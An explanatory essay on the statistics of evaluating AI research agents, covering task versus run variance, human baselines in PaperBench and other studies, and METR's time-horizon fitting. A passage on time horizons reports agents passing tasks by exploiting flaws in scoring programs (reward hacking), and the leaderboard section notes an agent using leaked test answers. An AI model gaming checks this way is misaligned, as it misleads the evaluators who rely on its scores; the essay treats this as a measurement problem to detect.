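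The evidence that better search caused the gain is weaker still. With R1 and a greedy policy throughout, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Replacing the greedy policy with Monte Carlo tree search then added 1.5 points, equivalent to a third of one competition. With o3, the two policies had similar medal rates. Toledo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 hours per run instead of 24. The greedy agent reached the highest medal rate, about 53%, while the tree search agent got worse after about 50 hours.

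Changes to the computing environment had effects at least as large. AIDE with o1-preview scored 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran it on their own system, up from a reported 35.2% and less than two points behind their best agent. They later raised AIRA-greedy from 47.7% to 55.0% by improving the infrastructure and letting o3 reason for longer. A comparison with an earlier published score can therefore mix the effect of a new method with that of faster hardware or more reliable software. Researchers could separate these effects by running both agents on the same system, but not by adding more runs.

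### Question noise and answer noise

The value of extra runs depends on whether the evaluator wants one agent's score or the difference between two agents' scores. Wang separates the error into noise from the choice of questions, which corresponds to B, and noise from a model giving different answers to the same question, which corresponds to W. Wang measures both kinds of noise in the differences between models, using more than 100,000 pairs.

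For these paired differences, answer noise was usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from varying answers. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repair tasks, the ratio was about one sixth when Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model.

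On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for significance at the 5% level if each model gets separate questions and answers each one once. Either pairing or averaging many answers per question reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones for single scores, where the choice of tasks is the largest source of variance. Comparing two agents on the same tasks cancels much of the between-task variance but none of the run-to-run variance, which is independent between agents. Averaging over runs therefore helps more in a paired comparison than it does for a single score.

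Wang also found that in paired comparisons with one run per question, the variance of the difference on a question is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the models' average success rate. This follows if two equally good models have the same chance of success on each question, and if those chances follow a beta distribution that puts most questions near 0 or 1. Run-to-run variance is then half of each model's total variance of p(1 − p), and subtracting one model's score from the other's doubles that half. AIRA-greedy's results come fairly close to this pattern, with run-to-run variance making up 41% of its total variance on the full suite and 47% on the subset.

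The rule may be less reliable for research agents than for language models. Wang attributes the cancellation to models learning from similar data with similar methods, but agents with different scaffolds may fail on different tasks. Wang also used only tests with right or wrong answers and did not correct for families of related questions.

### Removing the variety of ideas

A paired experiment on the same 22 tasks shows how uneven an effect can be. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, tested whether agents do better when their first few ideas differ. The standard agents had instructions to try different approaches and to move from simple ideas to complex ones. In the other version, the researchers replaced those instructions with one to propose similar ideas. Both versions used R1 and ran ten times per task.

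The greedy agent's medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6%, and the tree search agent's fell from 47.0% to 38.6%. The drops of 6.9 and 8.4 points equal 1.5 and 1.8 competitions. If the results varied between runs as much as AIRA-greedy's did with o3, the 95% intervals for the drops on these 22 tasks would be about 0 to 13 and 2 to 15 points, and both would just exclude zero. The average drop is 7.7 points, with an interval from 3 to 12, so the change in instructions probably reduced performance on these tasks.

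However, Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that about half of the decline came from two competitions. Both involve converting written text into its spoken form, one in English and the other in Russian. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and ran out of time. The standard agents sometimes made the same mistake, but they also tried methods that worked.

If half of the greedy agent's decline came from the two text competitions, its medal rate fell by an average of 38 points on each of them and by only 3.8 points on each of the other 20 tasks. Even if the drop was identical on those 20 tasks, the 95% interval for the average decline on similar competitions would be about −1 to 15 points. For the tree search agent, it would run from just below 0 to about 17. The two text competitions are also close to being one task family, so the evidence is weaker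 than 22 independent tasks would provide.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues obtained the same result with other measures, including the agents' average rank among human competitors, so the decline does not depend on where Kaggle set its medal thresholds. But all these measures come from the same runs on the same competitions, so they cannot show that the effect would extend to other tasks.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.57 between the variety of an agent's ideas and its medal rate on all 75 tasks, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The analysis used 11,000 runs and 264,000 hours of processor time, but the runs came from only 12 agents, each combining one of six language models with one of two scaffolds. The p-value matches a calculation that treats about 147 passes through the suite as independent. With 12 independent agents, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.05.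 The agents formed two clusters, with stronger models showing more variety, so the correlation may partly reflect the models' general ability.

### Can the leaderboard separate the top agents?

The table shows the top six entries on the *MLE-Bench* leaderboard as of April 2026. The errors are one standard error across passes.

| Agent | All 75 tasks | 22-task subset | Uses leaked test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
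| Disarray | 77.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.0 | Yes |
| LoongFlow | 62.7% ± 0.8 | 77.3% ± 0.0 | Yes |
| MLEvolve | 61.3% ± 1.3 | 80.3% ± 1.5 | Not reported |
| PiEvolve | 61.3% ± 0.8 | 80.3% ± 1.5 | Not reported |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | 59.6% ± 0.9 | 75.8% ± 1.5 | Not reported |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 56.4% ± 2.5 | 75.8% ± 1.5 | Not reported |

Disarray's error on the subset is zero because it won 20 medals in every pass. A fourth pass could still produce a different number of medals.

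The agents in second to fifth place are too close to separate. LoongFlow leads Famou-Agent 2.0 by 3.1 points, or 2.3 competitions, and the standard error of that difference is 1.2 points. With three passes per agent, the t multiplier is about 2.78, so a difference must reach 3.3 points to be significant. LoongFlow's lead is therefore not significant even on these 75 tasks, although it would be with the usual multiplier of 1.96. On the subset, LoongFlow scores below MLEvolve and PiEvolve.

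Claims that extend to similar competitions need larger gaps between agents' scores. For agents that win medals in about 61% of runs, Wang's rule gives a threshold of 11 points with one run per task. Three runs per task would reduce it to between 6 and 11 points, depending on how often the same tasks are hard for both agents. MLEvolve's lead of 4.9 points over ML-Master 2.0 is below that range.

Disarray leads MLEvolve by 16.4 points, enough to pass this test. But Disarray's developers report that it uses test answers that some competitions accidentally reveal. The repository lists four competitions with such leaks, which could account for at most 5.3 points of the lead. The remaining 11 points would still be slightly above the threshold of about 10 for this pair, although there may be unlisted leaks.

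The repository lists problems with 11 competitions, including five in the 22-task subset. In three of those five, the top score is so close to the median that a tiny change in accuracy can decide whether an agent wins a medal. A fourth reveals its answers, and the maintainers say that it should be dropped. They have postponed the corrections to a second version of the benchmark so that existing scores remain comparable. Until then, the competition that reveals its answers can change a score on the subset by 4.5 points, more than half of the improvement that Toledo and colleagues reported.

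## Comparing agents with human researchers on a few tasks

MLE-bench compares agents with humans using Kaggle's leaderboards, which already hold the scores of the teams that entered. Most research tasks have no leaderboard, so evaluators have to recruit people to attempt them and can seldom afford more than a few people on a few tasks. A different group of people might have scored higher or lower, which adds uncertainty that a comparison between two agents doesn't have.

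*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful comparisons of agents with human researchers. It asks agents to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning from scratch. The agent gets the paper and a graphics card but may not look at the original code, and it must write a program that reproduces the paper's results on a fresh machine. Starace and colleagues developed a rubric for each paper with one of its authors. Each rubric is a tree of pass-or-fail criteria weighted by importance, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the submission meets.

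### The human comparison in PaperBench

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working towards one. The human comparison covered four of the 20 papers, with three independent attempts at each. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, Starace and colleagues graded the three attempts at each paper and let only the best-scoring attempt continue.

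One of the four leaders stopped after 24 hours of work, so the main comparison uses the other three papers. The agent was OpenAI's o1, run in a scaffold that prevented it from finishing early.

| | People | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 3 | 3 |
| Attempts per paper | 3 | 3 |
| Working time | 48 hours | Up to 36 hours |
| Score used | The attempt that led after one week | Apparently the average of three runs |
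| Average score | 41.4% | 26.6% |

People therefore led by 14.8 points. The lead depends on the time allowed, because o1 was ahead in the early hours, improved little after the first hour, and fell behind only after 24 hours.

The three papers do not seem to have been unusually hard for o1, which averaged 24.4% on all 20 papers with the same scaffold and a 12-hour limit. No similar check exists for the human participants, who attempted none of the other 16 papers. They worked on the papers they felt most confident about replicating and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so their score is probably higher than a random PhD student working alone would get.

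Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is a small number, but they argue that counting papers can mislead because the rubrics contain 8,316 criteria. More criteria make the score for each paper more precise, but the criteria for one paper form a task family, since an agent that misunderstands the method will fail many of them together. Each paper has an average of 416 criteria. If criteria within a paper correlate at only 0.1, the 8,316 criteria provide as much information as about 200 independent ones, and the criteria for three papers provide as much as about 30. Splitting the rubrics into finer criteria would barely raise those numbers.

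Grading also adds some error. Grading one attempt by hand takes tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an AI judge, which was about 83% accurate on criteria that people had also graded. Random mistakes largely average out over hundreds of criteria, but a tendency to mark one style of code more leniently would still bias the scores.

### Tasks, people and runs

For each task, subtract the agent's score from the human score to get the human lead. Its average over a few tasks has three sources of error:

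- Tasks differ in how well they suit people and agents. Call the variance of the true lead across tasks D.
- People differ, so another person might have done better or worse on the same task. Call this variance P.
- The agent's runs differ, which is the run-to-run variance W.

With n tasks, h different people on each and k runs of the agent on each, the variance of the average lead is

D/n + P/(nh) + W/(nk)

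More people reduce only the second term and more runs reduce only the third, while more tasks reduce all three.

The formula changes if the same people attempt every task. Part of P is then general skill, and a skilled group raises the human score on every task. If S is the variance in general skill, it adds S/h to the variance of the average human score rather than S/(nh), so adding tasks does not reduce it. If general skill has a standard deviation of 10 points and the same three people attempt everything, the standard error cannot fall below 10/√3, or 5.8 points, however many tasks the suite has. PaperBench lies between the two designs, because eight people made twelve attempts and some of them must have worked on more than one paper.

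The published error bars for o1 in this comparison show the standard error across three repeats, so they reflect only W, which is probably the smallest of the three variances.

### An average lead of 15 points on three tasks

Suppose people lead an agent by 5, 15 and 25 points on three tasks. The average lead is 15 points, close to the lead in PaperBench, and the standard deviation is 10. The standard error is 10/√3 = 5.8 points. With three tasks, the t multiplier is 4.30, so the 95% confidence interval is 15 ± 24.8 points, or about −10 to +40.

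The human researchers won all three tasks, but the t interval for their true average lead still includes zero (p = 0.12). An interval using a multiplier of 1.96, or a bootstrap over the three tasks, would have excluded zero. Six tasks with the same mean and standard deviation would give a t interval from about 4.5 to 25.5.

If different people attempt each task, the t interval already reflects D, P and W. The 14.8-point lead in PaperBench would be significant by this test only if the leads on the three papers had a standard deviation below 6 points. Leads of 10, 15 and 20 points would meet that condition, but leads of 5, 15 and 25 would vary too much.

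Starace and colleagues conclude that models do not yet outperform the human baseline, which fairly describes the results on the three papers. It is less certain that people would lead o1 across all the papers that could have entered the suite, but the size of the lead makes this more likely than not. Starace and colleagues also present their agents' scores as a first baseline rather than the limit of what the models could do.

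### Why more people cannot replace more tasks

An evaluator who wants a narrower interval might recruit more people for the same three tasks, because a new rubric takes weeks of work. Psychologists have faced a similar choice between adding participants to an experiment and adding stimuli, such as words or photographs. Their usual power calculations treated the participants as a sample but the stimuli as fixed, so power rose towards 100% as the number of participants grew.

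Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments*, calculated power when participants and stimuli are both samples. They found that when every participant responds to every stimulus, power usually levels off below 100% as researchers add participants. The maximum depends on the stimuli and may be low when there are few of them.

The variance formula shows why this happens for research tasks. As the number of people grows, P/(nh) shrinks toward zero but D/n does not change. The table shows the effect for a true average lead of 15 points. It assumes normal distributions, a standard deviation of 10 points for the true lead across tasks, a standard deviation of 20 points between people on the same task, and unlimited runs of the agent. Different people attempt each task, and the test is a t test on the task-level leads.

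| People per task | Power with 3 tasks | Power with 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 27% |
| 3 | 17% | 49% |
| 10 | 25% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 32% | 83% |

With three tasks, a study would detect the lead less than a third of the time, even with an unlimited number of people. Six tasks with one person each give slightly more power than three tasks with ten people each, and need six human attempts instead of thirty.

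Part of the ceiling comes from the large t multiplier for three tasks. An evaluator who knew the standard deviation from earlier work could use 1.96 instead and would have much more power. Few research suites have enough earlier human results to estimate it.

The argument also applies to repeating a study. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, a follow-up paper by the same three psychologists, argues that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants, and that it often needs more stimuli than the original. If twelve new attempts at the same PaperBench papers gave the same lead, that would show that the first group of people was not unusual, but the papers still might be.

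### Taking the best of several attempts

Starace and colleagues used the best of three attempts as an "expert" score. This puts the human score above a typical participant's, and the gap grows with how much people differ. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight averages 1.42.

If PhDs attempting the same paper differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three will score about 8.5 points above the average participant. With a standard deviation of 17.5 points, selection alone would account for the whole 14.8-point lead in PaperBench. The real effect was probably smaller, because PaperBench chose the leader after one week and reported that person's score at 48 hours. One of the other two might have overtaken the leader with the same extra time. The selected score is therefore at or below the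 best of three at 48 hours, but probably above the average.

Choosing o1's best run as well would make the scores more comparable. The standard error for o1 in this scaffold was 0.7 points on the full suite. If that reflects the spread between three passes through 20 papers, runs on a single paper have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and taking the best of three would add about 4.6 points to o1's score. People would still lead by about 10 points. This estimate is rough because three passes are too few to measure the spread well.

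Even with equal numbers of attempts, whether to compare average or best scores depends on the purpose of the comparison. A laboratory deciding whether an agent could do the work of a typical researcher needs the average of each. If it would assign its best person to the job, the best of several attempts may be the better standard for people. For agents, the best of several is useful only when somebody can tell which attempt is best. In PaperBench, a grader makes that choice using a rubric hidden from the agent, but a laboratory replicating a new paper would have no such rubric.

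It is also hard to estimate a confidence interval for the best of three scores. Suppose three people score 20, 30 and 45 on one task. The highest score is 45 in 70% of bootstrap resamples, 30 in 26% and 20 in 4%, so the 95% interval runs from 20 to 45. The highest score averages about 40 across resamples, which is below the observed best of 45.

No resample can exceed 45, so the bootstrap gives a zero chance that the best of a second group of three people from the same population would score higher. The true chance is one half, because the top scorer of all six people is equally likely to be in either group. Taking the best of more attempts does not solve the problem. Even with a very large number of attempts, about 63% of resamples return exactly the observed maximum, so the bootstrap distribution does not approach the true one.

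A better way to estimate a best-of-three score is to collect more than three attempts. Ten attempts contain 120 groups of three, and the average of the best score in each group is an unbiased estimate of the expected best of three. With only three attempts, there is one group, so the estimate comes with no useful measure of its error.

An evaluator with only three attempts per task can still calculate a t interval from the spread between tasks. The interval uses one lead per task, calculated from the best human attempt. This works if every task has the same number of attempts and the same selection rule. With three tasks, the interval is again about 50 points wide.

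### Two research questions judged by their authors

Replicating a paper leaves out much of research, including choosing what to test and abandoning approaches that fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested these skills with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked that paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The answer was not yet online, so the agent could not look it up.

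They did this for two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus credits for graphics processors. The original authors scored the two results 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and left more than half of the model budget unspent.

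The agent failed both independent tasks, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar questions is 0% to 84%. An agent that succeeds on half of such questions would fail both tasks 25% of the time, while one that succeeds on 90% would fail both 1% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against near-human reliability but weak evidence about lower success rates.

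Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes a fault in the first scaffold a less likely explanation, but the number of tasks is still only two.

Kirgis and colleagues note that the reviewers may have been biased because they knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Blind review would remove these biases but has a large error of its own. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, they disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. This noise matters most for borderline papers and is unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2 from reviewers who rated their confidence at 5 and 4 out of 5.

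The human side of the comparison also involves selection, because both questions came from projects that people had turned into papers after months of work. Questions that people had tried and abandoned could not enter the sample. The study compares six days of an agent's work with the standard of a leading conference, so it cannot show how well a researcher would do in six days on a question chosen in advance.

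Kirgis and colleagues call their results "early evidence". They explain that they graded only two papers because detailed grading takes experts days, and that their own choices at each step could have affected the results. They plan to test newer models on a larger set. Their most useful evidence may be the record of how the agents failed, since a detailed account of three runs can reveal a weakness, though not how common it is.

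### Ten alignment failures and 28 people

A comparison with more tasks and more people gave the opposite result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safety training. The agents proposed training methods and data. Public benchmarks measured how much the behaviour decreased and whether the model kept its general abilities.

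As a human baseline, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The comparison appears to cover seven of the ten failures, which would mean four researchers per failure if they were spread evenly. The researchers' methods did worse than the best automated ones.

A sign test on seven failures, like one on the seven tasks of MLRC-Bench, is significant only if one side wins on all of them. The comparison could therefore support a claim about similar failures only if the agents won on all seven or led by consistent margins. Having 28 people makes the human score for each failure more reliable, but the small number of failures still limits the power.

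The selection rule favours the agents here, whereas in PaperBench it favoured the people. Each person's method was one-shot, with no chance to revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score comes from the best of the methods they tried. If an agent tried 20 methods for a failure, with the same average score and spread as the human methods, the best would still be expected to score 1.9 standard deviations above the human average. The agents could therefore lead because they had better ideas or because they made more attempts, and the comparison does not separate the two.

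The method selected as best may also have been lucky on the benchmark used to select it. Chen and colleagues checked for this by testing the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over, so luck on the original benchmarks does not explain them. These checks support the claim that the automated methods work, but they do not change the advantage the agents had over the people. That advantage may be realistic, since a laboratory can let agents try many methods.

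Chen and colleagues also started some agents with ideas from the human researchers and saw no improvement. They infer that current agents "may not need" guidance from experienced researchers. Even if this experiment covered all ten failures, a t test would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the average benefit were about as large as its standard deviation across failures. The experiment could easily miss a smaller benefit.

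Their main claim covers only failures that researchers can already measure well, and they say automating work on those "may be practical in the near term". This is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw, because an agent with a benchmark can try many methods and keep the best, but neither of the two NeurIPS questions came with a score to improve.

### When people set the standard

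METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has begun testing agents on work that no program can score. Its post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) covers abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the tests included two tasks that depend on judgement: designing new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored, and scoring philosophical arguments.

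METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America does not report how many they scored. The strength of this evidence depends on that number. If none of five independent designs were useful, the 95% interval for the share of useful designs would run from 0% to 52%. The upper limit would be 17% with 20 designs and 4% with 100. If one model produced all the designs in response to the same request, they would provide evidence closer to that from one task than from many.

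METR also describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings seem to use different standards, since a design can pass a minimum bar without being useful to METR. The rating depends on where the staff place the bar and which of them score the designs. Evaluators could estimate how much scores vary between staff by having several people score the same designs independently.

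Models performed worse than humans on the philosophical arguments. The task is probably the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset, which *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper et al., 2026) describes. METR (2026) had used it in September as one of five tasks in a pre-release test of Opus 5.5. METR called that evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in the developer's policies.

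LMCA contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them. One person, the reference rater, scored each critique on qualities such as clarity and correctness. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses this dataset to measure how far a model's ratings are from the reference rater's. For most critiques, half of the penalty comes from the difference in overall quality ratings. The paper calculates a bootstrap interval from the 747 critiques with complete ratings.

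With 747 critiques, the sampling error from the choice of critiques should be small, even if several critiques address the same position. But there is only one reference rater, so the data are not enough to estimate how much a model's score would change if someone else set the standard. A model might disagree with this rater about what makes a good argument but agree with another who is equally qualified.

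Westfall and colleagues described the same ceiling, with the roles of people and stimuli reversed. If human performance on this task is measured by agreement with the same reference rater, the gap between people and models also depends on whether the human participants share that rater's taste. Having a few more experts rate a hundred of the existing critiques would reduce this uncertainty more than adding a thousand critiques rated by the same person.

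Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the post's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Measuring a trend requires comparable scores over several years, so METR would have to keep both the tasks and the raters' standard constant.

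## The time horizon of a single model

A program can score every task in METR's best-known measurement, so the measurement does not depend on raters. A task's difficulty is measured by how long people need to finish it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes half the time. An agent with a horizon of two hours should pass about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually works several times faster than people do.

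Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, far more than most research suites. But tasks that an agent almost always passes provide little information about the limit of its ability, so the time horizon estimate for the strongest agents depends mainly on a few dozen long tasks and on an assumption about how success declines as tasks get longer.

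### From human times to a success curve

TH1.1 combines 66 very short software tasks, 157 software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks from HCAST, and five machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the method, estimates in a METR post that the ordinary average would be about 25% higher. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

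Each agent attempts each task about six to eight times, and each run either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's predicted chance of passing a task that takes people time t. Each agent has two fitted parameters, the horizon h and the slope β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so a larger β makes success fall faster as tasks get longer. The agent's predicted success rate is 80% on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β).

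Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two values imply a slope of about 0.6, which gives the following predictions.

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

Near the horizon, doubling a task's length lowers the predicted success rate by only 10 percentage points. A 10-point error in the agent's measured success on long tasks can therefore change the horizon by a factor of two.

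The definition of a pass can also have a large effect on the horizon. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before finalizing their scores. Suppose reviewers changed a fifth of Opus 4.6's passes to failures at every task length. Its success rate would then be 50% at the task length where the original curve gives 62.5%, so its horizon would fall from 12 hours to about 5.

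### Family weights and the bootstrap

To fit the curve, METR chooses the h and β that maximize the weighted log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve gives greater probability to the observed results:

Σ w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

The sum is over tasks. S is the share of the agent's runs on a task that passed, so extra runs do not give the task more weight. The weight w is 1/√m, where m is the number of tasks in the task's family.

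The suite has about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each. A family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 4, the geometric mean of 16 (the weight if the tasks were independent) and 1 (the weight if they were copies of one task). By the design-effect formula, 16 tasks provide as much information as four independent ones if their scores correlate at 0.2. METR found that removing the family weights changed the time horizons by less than 10%.

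METR calculates the 95% interval with a three-level bootstrap. It resamples families, then tasks within each family, then runs within each task, and recalculates the weights and refits the curve for each bootstrap sample. As with *TasteVal*, the interval therefore applies to a wider population of similar tasks.

Running each task more times would not narrow this interval much. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, the variance between tasks is twice the variance between runs of the same task, so unlimited runs would reduce the total variance by only a third compared with one run per task.

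The bootstrap also treats the human times as exact and assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape, so the published interval does not account for errors in either.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on two suites

When METR moved from its original suite to TH1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The table shows how the change affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025.

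| | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with a measured human time | 6 | 5 |
| Opus 4.5's 50% horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 95% interval | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Upper limit ÷ lower limit | 11.5 | 4.3 |

The horizon rose by 11%, while the width of its interval fell by 40% on a logarithmic scale. The width would have fallen by 14% if precision depended only on the total number of tasks, which rose from 170 to 228, and by 33% if it depended only on the number of long tasks, which rose from 14 to 31. The second figure is closer to the result, which suggests that the long tasks largely determine the precision for a model this strong, although the comparison is rough because METR changed other tasks too.

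However, TH1.1 has more long tasks than the original suite without having more that were timed with humans. Researchers estimated the lengths of 8 of the 14 long tasks in the original suite and 26 of the 31 in TH1.1. The bootstrap treats estimated and measured lengths alike, so its interval narrowed even though a larger share of the long tasks had uncertain lengths.

Some other models' estimates changed more. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR reports that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, although this GPT-4 estimate is just below its old lower limit of 4.0 minutes. Staying within the old interval is a weak test because the suites share about 155 tasks, while the interval allows for the variation from drawing an entirely new set. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly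 different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. TH1.1 may therefore measure a slightly different quantity, as well as being more precise.

METR also switched its evaluation software from Vivaria to Inspect, which AISI developed. On the original tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes (4.2 to 18.1) with Vivaria and 6.0 minutes (2.8 to 12.4) with Inspect. Although these intervals overlap heavily, GPT-4o scored significantly higher with Vivaria in a paired t test across the tasks.

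METR calculates each model's interval separately, so overlapping intervals do not show that two models have similar horizons. Kwa, writing for METR, notes that the error bars for relative comparisons are somewhat smaller because models' results are correlated. A paired bootstrap would account for this correlation by drawing the same task families and tasks for both models and recording the ratio of their horizons in each resample.

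### How easy tasks affect a 12-hour estimate

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method and tested how much its other choices affected the results. The software had regularized the fit by subtracting a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood. Regularization usually prevents extreme estimates, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

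Occasional failures on easy tasks also make the curve too shallow. A failure reduces the log-likelihood by 0.69 when the curve predicts a success rate of 50%, but by 6.9 when it predicts 99.9%. Maximizing the likelihood therefore lowers the predictions for easy tasks, mostly by flattening the whole curve.

A model's results on tasks of a few minutes can change its estimated performance on tasks of many hours. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

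METR tried several curves that are less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One gave every task at least a 0.5% chance of failure, and others had thicker tails or no assumed shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining families and checked its predictions for the missing one. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model made the best predictions, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information, which is a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

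### The influence of RE-Bench

METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them. The other 34, including all five RE-Bench tasks, have public descriptions and solutions. Excluding the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Four RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of this difference. Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its runs on each, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized RE-Bench. A more likely explanation is that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimization, which the RE-Bench tasks emphasize. It also did well on other optimization tasks.

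Even if the results are genuine, they show how much a few tasks can affect the horizon. RE-Bench makes up only 2% of the suite, but METR's labels suggest that each RE-Bench task is the only member of its family. Each therefore has a weight of 1, compared with one third for a task in a family of nine. The bootstrap also draws the five RE-Bench tasks independently. If they all depend on the same optimization skill, they provide less information than five independent tasks, and the published interval is too narrow.

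RE-Bench is also the part of the suite closest to machine learning research. An evaluator estimating a time horizon for such research alone would have only these five tasks and the machine learning tasks in HCAST.

### Errors in the task lengths

The human time for each task is an estimate. METR used tasks that several people had completed to calculate how much their times varied. One person's time is within a factor of about three of the task's true length in 80% of cases. That factor falls to about 1.8 for the geometric mean of three successful attempts and rises to about four for a researcher's estimate.

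Errors in the estimated task lengths can bias a model's time horizon. A task can have one of the longest estimates in the suite because it takes a long time or because its estimate is much too high, so the longest estimates are probably too high on average. An agent that passes those tasks gets credit for harder work than it did, which raises its 50% horizon. Random errors also weaken the relationship between estimated length and success, which makes the fitted curve shallower and generally lowers the 80% horizon.

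METR first tested the effect by capping every task length at eight hours. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%. Some remained above eight hours, which suggests that extreme overestimates of a few long tasks' lengths do not explain the high results.

METR then used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). The errors in the human times are unknown and can't be removed directly, so this method adds more error and measures how the horizon changes. METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors, with larger errors for lengths that researchers had estimated than for those that people had timed. It did this 200 times at each level of added error, refitting the curve each time. Finally, it extrapolated the relationship between error and horizon backwards to estimate the horizon with no error.

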